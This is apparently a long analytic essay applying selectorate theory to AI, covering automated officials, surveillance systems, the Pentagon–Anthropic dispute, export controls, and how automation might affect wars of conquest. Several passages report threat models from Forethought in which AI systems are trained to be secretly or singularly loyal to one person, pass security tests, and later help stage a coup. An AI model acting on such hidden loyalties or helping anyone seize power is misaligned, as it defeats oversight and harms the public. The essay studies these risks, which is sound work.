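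Rulers with similar incomes can also treat their people very differently. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. Oman greatly expanded its public services, while most people in Equatorial Guinea remained extremely poor. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt, but they doubt that such threats would work against a ruler who used AI to detect nearly every plot.

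### Officials who refuse, delay or leak

In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing with it. Nixon could have replaced Walters, but a successor would still have needed tax inspectors willing to carry out the investigations.

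Rulers have depended on administrators because no one person can assess millions of tax returns or check every building permit. Officials also know more about each case than the ruler does, so she can't easily tell a deliberately slow investigation from a difficult one. She can often replace an official who refuses an order, as she can a soldier, but one unhappy official is enough to leak it. If 100 officials know about an illegal order and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if only five officials know.

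Forethought's report warns that leaders could remove this check by replacing officials with AI. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use powers it has but lacks the staff to exercise. A tax office that can audit 1,000 people a year has to choose its cases carefully. If it could audit a million, a leader could have every donor to a rival party investigated without breaking any rule about who may be audited.

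An AI system would not leak information on moral grounds unless its developers had trained it to report wrongdoing. But it might keep a complete record of its instructions, which a court or a later government could read. A leader who wanted secrecy would have to control the records as well as the system.

Tax inspectors rarely belong to the winning coalition, since a leader can usually survive without their political support, but their work helps to keep the coalition large. Voters can remove a president only if officials register them, count their ballots honestly and leave opposition parties alone. If AI did these officials' work on the president's orders, W could shrink from half the voters to a small circle while the constitution stayed the same. Forethought therefore considers it especially dangerous to replace people in electoral commissions with AI loyal to a leader.

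### AI that obeys one person

In Forethought's report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call AI "singularly loyal" if it serves only one person or a small group. They do not expect this by default, because many people will want government systems to obey the law. But a president already has legitimate authority over the officials AI would replace and could demand the same authority over the new systems. Developers might train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. In a war or other emergency, the government might also skip some of the usual checks.

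The report's scenarios require much more capable AI than existed when the report came out in April 2025. AI would have to surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and public administration, and control robots that do physical work. For singular loyalty to threaten a country, its government would also have to use such systems in important institutions. The argument doesn't require a dictatorship or a single dominant AI company.

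After a coup, the new ruler could replace even her closest human allies. The earlier illustration suggests that she would gain a great deal by replacing the last of them. A leader with ten supporters spent about 28 per cent of revenue, and by the same formula a leader with one supporter would still spend about 25 per cent, since a challenger could offer that person everything for a round. Cutting the coalition from ten people to one would therefore save her only about 3 per cent of revenue, while needing nobody would save the other 25 per cent. A ruler who had automated nearly everything might still have to spend a large share of revenue on the loyalty of the few people who could switch it off.

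In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups from what he calls executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on her power, often by steps that look legal. Officials matter most in executive coups because the head of state needs tax inspectors, prosecutors and election officials to cooperate for months or years, whereas a military coup can be over in a day.

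By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a 2025 paper on AI and law, contends that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents could break the law or undermine the regime, while the people they replaced would become disaffected. Strong states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which a machine can only simulate.

The point about simulated loyalty seems less damaging than the point about control. A ruler who wants votes miscounted needs a system that will miscount them, whether or not it believes in her cause. A challenger wins over human officials by offering them more than the ruler does, usually a few at a time. But an AI system has no place in the coalition to lose, so the loyalty effect does not keep it on the ruler's side, and anyone who gained control of its instructions could turn every copy against the ruler at once.

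### Watching people and arresting them

Surveillance is probably the easiest part of repression for AI to automate. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. They studied six systems from six countries, tracing each from original idea to present use. The table also lists the work that each system leaves to people.

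| System | Country | Task of the software | Task that remains for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Searching the records and stopping drivers |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Comparing passers-by with a watchlist | Questioning and arresting them |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Scoring welfare applications | Investigating applicants |
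| Lavender | Israel | Marking suspected militants | Approving and carrying out strikes |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flagging people as suspicious | Questioning and detaining them |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognising faces in the Moscow metro | Detaining people |

Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Some governments reused administrative data for policing or political punishment, and some had rules that failed to deter misuse. Security and military systems under central control often escaped formal oversight, while systems with many separate operators made it hard to hold anyone responsible. A large-coalition state could therefore build much of what it would need for repression before its coalition shrank.

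The study also found that human oversight often failed because users did not follow the rules. Officers who reviewed Lavender's targets reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each. At that speed, one compliant person could approve 1,440 decisions in an eight-hour day, as many as 90 careful people who spent half an hour on each. The leader would therefore need far fewer people to agree, even if every decision still required a human signature and everyone kept the formal power to refuse.

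Six cases cannot show how many police officers AI replaces. Sania and colleagues also chose systems with enough public documentation to study, which may leave out the most secret ones. Older evidence suggests that watching people and controlling them are separate problems. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants, together about one for every 60 residents. AI could now do much of their listening, reading and filing. But on 9 November, when a huge crowd gathered at a Berlin border crossing at night, the Stasi officer in charge, Harald Jäger, opened the gate without orders. Better information about the crowd would not have made him more willing to use force against it.

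Better information a week earlier might have helped the regime more. Dispersing a crowd of 50,000 people could take 5,000 officers, while detaining its 50 organisers the night before could take 200. The ruler can choose those 200 for their loyalty, and few of them will face a crowd that includes their neighbours. Surveillance can reduce the number of police a ruler needs, even if machines make no arrests, as long as the protest has organisers to find. The crowd at the Berlin border had almost none, because people went there after hearing a confused announcement on television.

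### How far replacement has gone

Surveys of how many people use AI at work reveal little about replacement. They cover people who still have jobs, so they miss anyone AI has already replaced. They also cannot show whether an employer could operate without the workers who use AI. If AI makes ten caseworkers 40 per cent faster, their office could handle the same cases with about seven people, but it would still have to close if all seven walked out.

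Tax revenue is a better guide to whether governments still need workers. Taxes on labour drove OECD countries' tax revenue to a record high in 2024, according to the OECD (2025), and social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries that had data. The increase shows that governments in need of money still turned to taxing wages, but it does not prove that people were doing more work, because part of it came from higher tax rates.

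Drago and Laine suggest watching for when the revenue of ordinary states starts to look like that of countries that depend on oil or minerals. By that measure, the change had barely begun in the latest figures. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) reports that corporate income tax supplied 11.9 per cent of OECD countries' tax revenue in 2023, about half as much as personal income tax, and that its share had fallen since 2022. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers the worry about the tax base overstated and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around it. The figures are consistent with that view, but they predate most of the recent progress in AI and would lag behind a sudden change.

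Governments have automated some administrative decisions, though often without removing the people responsible for them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, but he kept legal responsibility for it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an older and much simpler system, went further in removing officials from individual decisions. It compared welfare payments with annual tax records and assumed that people had earned their income evenly through the year. If the numbers did not match, recipients had to repay money unless they could prove the calculation wrong. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand, while the automated scheme could start about that many cases in a week.

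Many of the resulting demands were unlawful. Human officials were not much of a safeguard. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law, but the scheme went ahead. It collapsed in 2019 after recipients challenged the demands in court.

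## Whether AI suppliers and existing institutions keep coalitions wide

A government that replaced its tax inspectors with AI would still depend on the company that built the system and the people who kept it running. Premise 4 holds only if a leader who needs less labour can shrink the coalition without coming to depend on new suppliers and operators like these.

Suppliers matter most where coalitions are already small. If a ruler replaces six garrison commanders with six engineers whose support is essential, W stays at six. But if a president who needs 20 million votes could rely on 200 engineers and executives instead, W would fall by 99.999 per cent, even counting all 200 as supporters. Suppliers can stop a small coalition from shrinking to nothing, but only elections and other institutions can keep a coalition of millions wide.

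### When a supplier counts as a supporter

A supplier belongs to the winning coalition if the leader would lose office without its help before she could replace it or force it to continue. Suppose a leader controls her capital with AI surveillance and armed robots, and a new supplier would need 180 days to take over. If she could stay in power for only 30 days without the system and couldn't force the supplier to keep running it, the supplier is in her coalition. If loyal police could keep her in power for a year, the same supplier with the same contract would be outside the coalition, because she would have time to replace it.

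The table gives rough timings for a government that has its own copy of a model, installed in a commercial data centre.

| Supplier | Effect of a refusal | When the leader would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Everything that runs there stops | At once |
| Staff who operate and repair military systems | Machines stand idle or break down | Within days or weeks |
| Model developer | The installed model still works but falls behind newer ones | After months |
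| Chip maker | Existing chips still work, but the government cannot add more | After a year or more |

Chip makers are the hardest AI suppliers to replace, but they are unlikely to become supporters a ruler must satisfy, because their refusal to sell her chips would take so long to hurt her. Operating staff are easier to replace but could bring her down much sooner by refusing to work. She can send guards to seize a data centre, but the guards may not know how to run it.

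How much a leader must pay a supplier for an essential job depends on how many companies could do it. In the earlier illustration, a leader who needed one supporter out of 1,000 candidates spent about 25 per cent of revenue. The same formula gives 31 per cent if only five companies could fill that role, 45 per cent if two could, and 100 per cent if only one could. A sole supplier risks nothing by changing sides, because any challenger would need it too, so the loyalty effect disappears.

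A supplier might also want power for itself. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could train AI systems, such as military robots, to be secretly loyal to him. The robots could pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A ruler who fears this has a reason to keep several suppliers or to build her own AI, although the engineers who build it could make it secretly loyal to themselves.

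### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

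On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

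Hegseth's two threats fit opposite views of who depended on whom, since a government has little reason to compel a supplier it can easily replace. The Pentagon clearly valued Claude. A day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary wrote to Anthropic about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

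Anthropic was still a contractor and not a supporter. Its refusal did not threaten the president's hold on office, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Its main defence agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and by June the company's valuation had passed $900 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The ban on dealing with military contractors was a greater threat to the company. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

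Anthropic also had little control over models it had already delivered. Lin found that the company's limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down an installed model. Unlike a soldier, who can refuse an order when it arrives, a supplier in this position has to refuse before delivery, through the contract or the model's training. It regains leverage when the government wants a newer version.

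Training can make a difference, however. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals judges observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, the federal disease-control agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

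### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

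Export controls usually govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes applying them to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. According to Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

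This is strong evidence that the American government can stop a leading developer from selling its best products, but weaker evidence that it could make a developer work. A ruler who depends on AI needs the service to continue, so shutting down the company would hurt her too. She could order its engineers to build the next model, but they could drag out the work, as unwilling officials do. Hegseth might have tested this by carrying out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, but he excluded the developer instead.

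The government has since extended its influence over other developers. In early August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is not voluntary in practice. If so, a leader could gain power over every major supplier through rules that voters and most legislators have never read.

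### States that import AI

A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 in June lost access to it for 19 days and had no authority over Anthropic or the Commerce Department. States that import AI may face more such interruptions. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other foreign governments.

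A state that gets its AI from a domestic company can put legal pressure on the company, tax it or arrest its executives. A state that imports AI can usually only offer money or look for another supplier. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine depended heavily on Starlink and could not force him to extend it.

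A foreign supplier, or the government that controls it, has no formal say in choosing the importing state's leader. It therefore falls outside the selectorate, even if it could remove her from power by switching off her security system. Her domestic coalition might shrink while she became more dependent on that supplier or government.

Foreign aid seems to have widened coalitions in some countries, such as Benin and Zambia, and helped keep them narrow in others, such as Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. A patron that cared about democracy could make broad elections a condition of supplying AI, but one that wanted a military base or a mining concession might prefer a client with few supporters to compensate.

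An importer can protect itself by running a copy of a model on its own computers. Anthropic's inability to shut down the Pentagon's installed models suggests that this would work even with a model kept private by its developer, if the developer agreed to install it. The importer would still eventually need foreign chips and newer versions, but a ruler who has years to find a replacement is much harder to blackmail than one who has days.

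### Elections, courts and war funding

Elections keep a coalition wide only while the leader cannot control the count. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result. Raffensperger refused, and Trump could not dismiss him because Georgia's voters had elected him. A federal system protects elections best when it gives key tasks to people whose jobs do not depend on the national leader.

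It is a weaker barrier to force. In 1957 President Eisenhower took command of the Arkansas National Guard from the state's governor, who had used it to keep Black students out of a school. Eisenhower's purpose was admirable, but a president with worse aims has the same power. With an army of machines, she might not need the Guard at all.

Voters could also punish a leader for automating the armed forces. However, in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force but not of military AI in general. A leader might therefore automate supply, surveillance and target selection without losing many votes.

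Courts gave Anthropic some protection. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. A court can protect a supplier from punishment without making the leader depend on it again. The ruling came exactly six months after the president's order, so the planned phase-out had already ended.

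Anthropic had challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend it, partly because they did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict". In September they upheld it two to one. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that the Pentagon insisted after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Because of the second designation, the Pentagon could say this without necessarily defying her.

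The merits are still in dispute. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. It asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to do so in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

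Judges sometimes restrain a president in wartime. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and Truman gave them back. But the April decision suggests that a leader who wants more control over her AI suppliers will meet less resistance from courts during a war.

A legislature can use its control over funding to restrain a war only if the leader needs its money. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years but had to summon it in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots. Suppose a president can spend $10 billion on a war from funds the legislature has already approved. A war that costs $60 billion a year would use up that money in two months. If machines cut the cost to $6 billion a year, she could fight for 20 months before asking for more.

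The legislature can still forbid spending on a particular war. In 1973 the US Congress cut off money for bombing Cambodia, although few Americans were in danger, and the bombing stopped. This check could survive automation, but legislators would have to act against a war already under way instead of declining to fund a new one.

### Supporters who fear being next

Supporters' resistance to a purge is another barrier. The earlier example with a selectorate of 1,000 shows how strong that resistance could be. The table sets the welfare of a supporter in a coalition of 400 at 100.

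| Coalition size (W) | Welfare of a supporter | Welfare of someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 98 | 49 |
| 10 | 175 | 16 |

Suppose the leader with 400 supporters plans to keep only ten. If all 400 have the same chance of staying, each can expect an average welfare of about 20. The leader gives her supporters just enough to make them stay, so anyone who expects less than 100 would do better with a challenger who kept the coalition at 400. A supporter would need at least a 53 per cent chance of being among the ten to prefer the cut. The 400 supporters' chances must add up to ten, so at most 18 of them can have odds that good. At least 382 should therefore want to remove the leader as soon as they learn of the plan.

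She can weaken this resistance by letting far more than 18 people believe they are safe. She can also introduce the machines gradually and present each step as a way to save money. Her supporters have to act before the machines work, because afterwards she needs only ten of them.

Replacing the leader may not save the coalition either, because the challenger would inherit the same machines and the same temptation to shrink it. If he rewarded his supporters generously for one round and then cut the coalition to ten, a defector could expect about 65. That is much better than 20, so the supporters should still desert, but to get back to 100 they need a rule that binds the next leader too.

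A few hundred legislators, governors and generals might agree on such a rule. Millions of voters would find it harder, since each may leave the effort to others. The fear of being dropped therefore protects a large coalition best when voters have organised representatives who would also lose their places.

### Safeguards and their weak points

One proposed rule would require government AI to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise. This would protect only against what the law forbids. The Pentagon was already asking only for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected in part that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A leader with a compliant legislature could also change the law the AI must follow.

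A second approach is to divide control. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several providers enlarges the coalition a leader must satisfy only if she needs more than one of them. Suppose there are three providers, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of helping her seize power. If any one of them could equip the whole force, her chance of finding a willing provider rises from 30 per cent with a single provider to 66 per cent with three. If each controls a third of the force and she needs two of them, her chance falls to 22 per cent.

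Governments could also keep humans in key posts, such as those responsible for approving strikes or certifying elections. These people are a safeguard only if they have time to think and the leader cannot easily replace them. Military commanders will resist anything that slows them down. A Pentagon under secretary complained that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time before exceeding one of its limits.

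Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It argues that she could not remove some of them on her own, and that even powerful people have reason to support them while nobody knows who might seize power. The 400 supporters face similar uncertainty until the leader chooses which ten to keep. Nearly all of them should favour a rule against the cut, but they would have to adopt it while she still needed their support.

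## Whether smaller coalitions would mean more wars for private gain

If the safeguards fail and a leader cuts her coalition from 400 supporters to ten, Premise 5 predicts that private-benefit wars will become more common. But the machines that let her do without the other 390 people would also make fighting cheaper. They might make conquered land cheaper to hold too, leaving her more to hand out after a victory. These three changes affect war differently and may not arrive together.

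### Three changes in one example

The earlier rule for war effort, with spoils included, covers all three. Supporters prefer the effort when its value to the whole coalition, including the spoils (Z) left after the leader has paid to govern the conquered land, exceeds its cost (R):

Wv + Z > R

In the table, v (the value of victory to each supporter apart from spoils) stays at $20, and the effort is assumed to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

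| Coalition size (W) | Cost of the effort (R) | Value of victory to the coalition without spoils (Wv) | Spoils needed before the leader fights hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $1,000 | $8,000 | None |
| 10 | $1,000 | $200 | More than $800 |
| 400 | $300 | $8,000 | None |
| 10 | $300 | $200 | More than $100 |

A smaller coalition on its own makes a leader less likely to fight hard. If fighting hard costs $1,000 and victory would bring $500 in spoils, a leader with 400 supporters fights hard, while a leader with ten gives the money to those supporters instead. If the cost falls to $300, both fight hard, but the leader with ten supporters does so mainly for the spoils. Spoils make up 71 per cent of what victory is worth to the smaller coalition, compared with 6 per cent for the larger one.

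If the cost fell below $200, the ten supporters would favour the effort even without spoils. Very cheap force could therefore remove the difference in effort between large and small coalitions, at least in wars that extra money can win. If the effort raised the chance of victory by only 25 percentage points, the leader with ten supporters would need spoils of more than $3,800 at the higher cost and more than $1,000 at the lower cost.

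Cheaper occupation raises Z, and a modest saving can raise it a great deal. Suppose a province yields $1.1 billion a year and occupying it takes 20,000 soldiers at $50,000 each, or $1 billion in total. That leaves $100 million. If machines take over half of the soldiers' work at a fifth of the cost, the occupation's cost falls to $600 million and the net spoils rise fivefold to $500 million.

These calculations concern how hard a leader fights once she is at war, not how often she goes to war. A leader whose enemies expect her to fight hard may get what she wants by threatening them. In the earlier ultimatum example, war was more likely when the state making demands had a smaller coalition, and less likely when the state receiving them had one.

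### Who gains and who pays

A leader's willingness to go to war depends on how her share of the gains compares with her share of the costs. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, call the ratio of these shares political bias. A leader who would receive 30 per cent of the gains and bear 10 per cent of the costs has a bias of three, and so does one who would receive 3 per cent and bear 1 per cent. A leader with a bias of one weighs gains and costs as the whole country would.

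Their model allows a threatened country to pay for peace. Suppose two countries each have $100, an even chance of winning and a leader who will keep any agreement. The winner takes $20 from the loser, and fighting costs each country $10. Leader A has a bias of three, so she counts her country's average winnings of $10 as $30. Her costs are $20, including $10 spent on fighting and an average of $10 lost to the enemy. She therefore prefers war, but a payment of about $3.33 would change her mind, because she also counts that money at three times its value. Leader B has a bias of one and would pay up to $10 to avoid the war, so they settle.

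If machines cut the cost of fighting to $2 for each country, A will want at least $6 to stay at peace and B will pay no more than $2, so they will fight. If both leaders had a bias of one, neither would want war at either cost.

| Cost of fighting to each country | Least that A will accept | Most that B will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.33 | $10 | A payment keeps the peace |
| $2 | $6 | $2 | War |

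This supports premise 5 well because it shows how cheap force and a leader who takes more than her share could together cause a war that neither would cause alone. A smaller coalition won't necessarily have this effect. A leader who dismisses her supporters and keeps their share of the spoils may also have to pay for more of the war herself. If her shares of the gains and the costs both double, her bias stays the same. Bias can also arise in a large-coalition state, for instance if a war would help a president win re-election or enrich companies run by friends.

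People who expect to suffer from a war could also pay off the influential people at home who want it. *War as a Redistributive Problem* (2021) argues that unequal influence matters less for war when little money is lost in moving it between groups. Suppose a few generals would gain $30 from a war that would cost everyone else $50. If no money is lost, the others can pay the generals $40 to stay at peace, and both groups are better off than they would be with a war. If half of every payment is lost, the others must give up $60 to deliver $30, which is more than the war would cost them.

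AI could reduce that loss by making taxes harder to evade. A ruler who can take what she wants from her own citizens has less reason to risk a war for a neighbour's revenue. The case for premise 5 could therefore be weaker in countries where AI gives the ruler the most control at home.

### More fighting with less to show for it

In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) expects automation to make war more frequent but less decisive. He reasons that governments fight more readily when their own people are safe. But war ends many disputes by revealing which side is stronger and how much each will suffer to win, and a government that risks only machines reveals little about how much it would suffer. The loser can build more machines and refuse the victor's terms, much as Saddam Hussein stayed in Kuwait in 1991 through a long bombing campaign.

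Indecisive wars are a poor way for a leader to gain land. A captured oilfield brings in little money if the former owner can keep attacking the pipeline. Raids suit her better because she can take goods or money without holding territory. If Gartzke is right, wars for private gain might become more common, but mostly as small, repeated attacks rather than large conquests. He also warns that such skirmishes could escalate when rivals test how far each will go.

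The same reasoning leads Gartzke to expect more attacks on civilians. In 1993, the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia. If the Americans had sent only machines, their opponents would have had nobody to kill on the battlefield and might have given up or attacked people elsewhere. A war between two robot armies could also lead to attacks on civilians, since the side that loses its machines need not accept defeat until the other side threatens something it values more.

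Gartzke's main historical evidence comes from the Second World War. Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another trench war. When their crews could not hit military targets reliably, they bombed whole cities. Modern weapons are far more accurate, so accidental killing on that scale is less likely, but accuracy does not remove the incentive to kill civilians on purpose.

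Attacks on civilians would restrain leaders with large coalitions more than leaders with small ones. A president who needs 20 million votes has reason to fear such attacks, because many of the victims would be voters or their relatives. A ruler with ten supporters can house them all behind guarded walls. Retaliation could therefore restore much of the risk of war for large-coalition leaders but add little for small-coalition leaders, unless the enemy can find their supporters.

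In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides on what automation means for popular rule, Gartzke limits the claim that wars would become more frequent. He argues that when the effects of a change in technology are obvious to everyone, it should alter where states fight or what they fight over more than whether they fight. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose new drones raise one state's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent and war still costs each side $20. If both sides know this, that state can demand $20 more and the other will give it, so war is no more likely than before.

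The danger comes from changes that the two sides judge differently. In a dispute over $100, the state with the drones might expect a 70 per cent chance of victory while its rival still believes the odds are even. If war would cost each side $20, the first state will accept as little as $50 and the second will concede up to $70, so they can still settle. If war would cost each side only $5, the first state wants at least $65 and the second will concede no more than $55, so they cannot. When war is cheaper, a smaller misjudgment can prevent a settlement. AI may also make misjudgments more common, because a foreign government can count tanks more easily than it can judge software.

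Targets that do recognise the threat may concede before any fighting starts. Gartzke expects some of the extra aggression to lead to concessions instead of fighting, and considers the overall effect on one-sided conflicts uncertain. A ruler could then grow rich at her neighbours' expense while the number of wars barely changed. In that case, Premise 5 would fail.

### Whether conquest would pay again

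Governments rarely conquer countries for profit today, partly because it takes so many people to hold them. Gartzke thinks the labour cost of occupation helped end European colonialism, and notes that "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." Dealing with a local dictator became cheaper than policing the population. Ground robots that patrol streets could make policing the cheaper option again and bring what Gartzke calls in his slides a "second colonial era".

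The slides describe a government as choosing whether to make, buy or take what it wants. Suppose a government wants materials worth $100. Producing a substitute at home costs $80, importing the materials costs $90 and seizing them costs $120. If machines cut only the cost of seizure, to $60, the government will seize the materials. But if AI also cuts the cost of production at home to $40, it has no reason to invade. General-purpose AI would probably lower both costs. The temptation to invade should last longest for things factories cannot make, such as land, ore and control of a strait.

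Looting also works better in some economies than in others. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argues that conquering the most advanced countries has become much less profitable because their firms spread production across borders and depend on foreign partners, and much of their wealth lies in what people know. An invader who captures one factory may find that its parts are useless without the rest of the network. Gartzke similarly expects governments to rely on rewarding knowledge workers, because force does not work well on them.

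The political scientist Peter Liberman argued the opposite in a 1996 book. He found that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in western Europe, could suppress resistance and extract substantial wealth from industrial societies. Brooks replies that Liberman's cases may be unusually favourable to the occupier, since a country that is easy to defeat, like France in 1940, may also be easy to hold. Brooks also thinks the Soviet empire in eastern Europe fits Liberman's argument poorly. In 1988, the Soviet premier was shocked to learn that subsidies to eastern European allies were costing about $17 billion a year.

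Both writers assume that an advanced economy needs workers, but AI could make that less true. If machines did most of a country's skilled work, a conqueror might gain more by seizing its data centres than by capturing programmers, who can work slowly or flee. The defenders could still erase the software or destroy the chips before leaving, and the conqueror would still need spare parts from abroad. Brooks's point about dispersed production may therefore hold for longer than his point about knowledge.

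Even if occupation were cheap, states would also not necessarily occupy for profit. Gartzke expects states to choose targets more for strategy than for plunder, with powerful states toppling governments that defy them. Some of these wars would serve aims that large-coalition leaders also have. A democracy that removed a hostile regime and policed the country with robots might be fighting for security. Such a war would add to the number of wars without supporting premise 5.

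### When the enemy has cheap machines too

The effort rule, as applied so far, takes the enemy's strength as fixed. If both sides can buy the same machines, a lower price may lead each to buy more without making victory any cheaper. The price of a single attack has fallen much further than the price of winning. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasters expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Casualties have still been heavy on both sides, and drones now cause more of them than any other weapon.

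Cheap weapons can also make occupation more expensive. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) judges the strategic importance of a military AI system by whether it lets one side destroy an enemy's forces for a fraction of what the enemy must spend to defend or replace them. An insurgent's weapons can meet that test as easily as an empire's. In the province that yields $1.1 billion, the automated occupation left $500 million a year. If its patrol robots cost $20,000 each and the residents destroyed 25,000 of them a year, replacing them would use up the whole $500 million. Ukraine's experience with ground robots that last only a few missions suggests that residents with good drones could inflict such losses, though an unarmed population would be much easier to rob.

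Heavy spending on machines might tempt rulers into war, since victory would let them stop spending. The autocrat in the earlier illustration of Fearon's model spent 20 per cent of revenue on arms and needed a 44 per cent chance of winning to prefer war. She would need a 53 per cent chance if cheaper machines cut arms spending to 5 per cent of revenue, but only a 28 per cent chance if competition pushed it up to 50 per cent.

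Small wars could contribute to such competition by showing other governments what the weapons can do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether faster competition would make war between great powers more likely. Arms races do not reliably cause wars, and their effect depends on existing rivalries, on whether the weapons favour attackers and on whether each side is really responding to the other. The paper also notes that much of the investment in autonomous weapons might have happened anyway.

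Large-coalition leaders would have the same machines and might respond to them more strongly, because they had worried more about casualties. Suppose ten wars begin each decade, two of them mainly for private benefit. If the machines raise the total to 16, with three mainly for private benefit, such wars have become more common even though their share has fallen from 20 to 19 per cent. These totals would not show how much coalition size contributed. A better test would compare states with similar weapons and neighbours whose coalitions had shrunk by different amounts.

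### A leader who needs almost nobody

Cheap force could let a leader ignore her supporters' views on war before she can do without the supporters altogether. In the earlier illustration, the leader with ten supporters would keep about $720 of her $1,000 revenue. She could pay for a $300 war effort herself without cutting anyone's reward, but not for a $1,000 one. The leader with 400 supporters would keep only about $200 and could pay for neither. The effort rule assumes that money for war comes out of the supporters' shares, so it does not describe the choice of a ruler who can pay from her own surplus.

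The ten supporters might still object if defeat would endanger them too. If AI let the leader do without them, even this restraint would disappear. Selectorate theory could then explain little, because nobody's defection could remove her from power.

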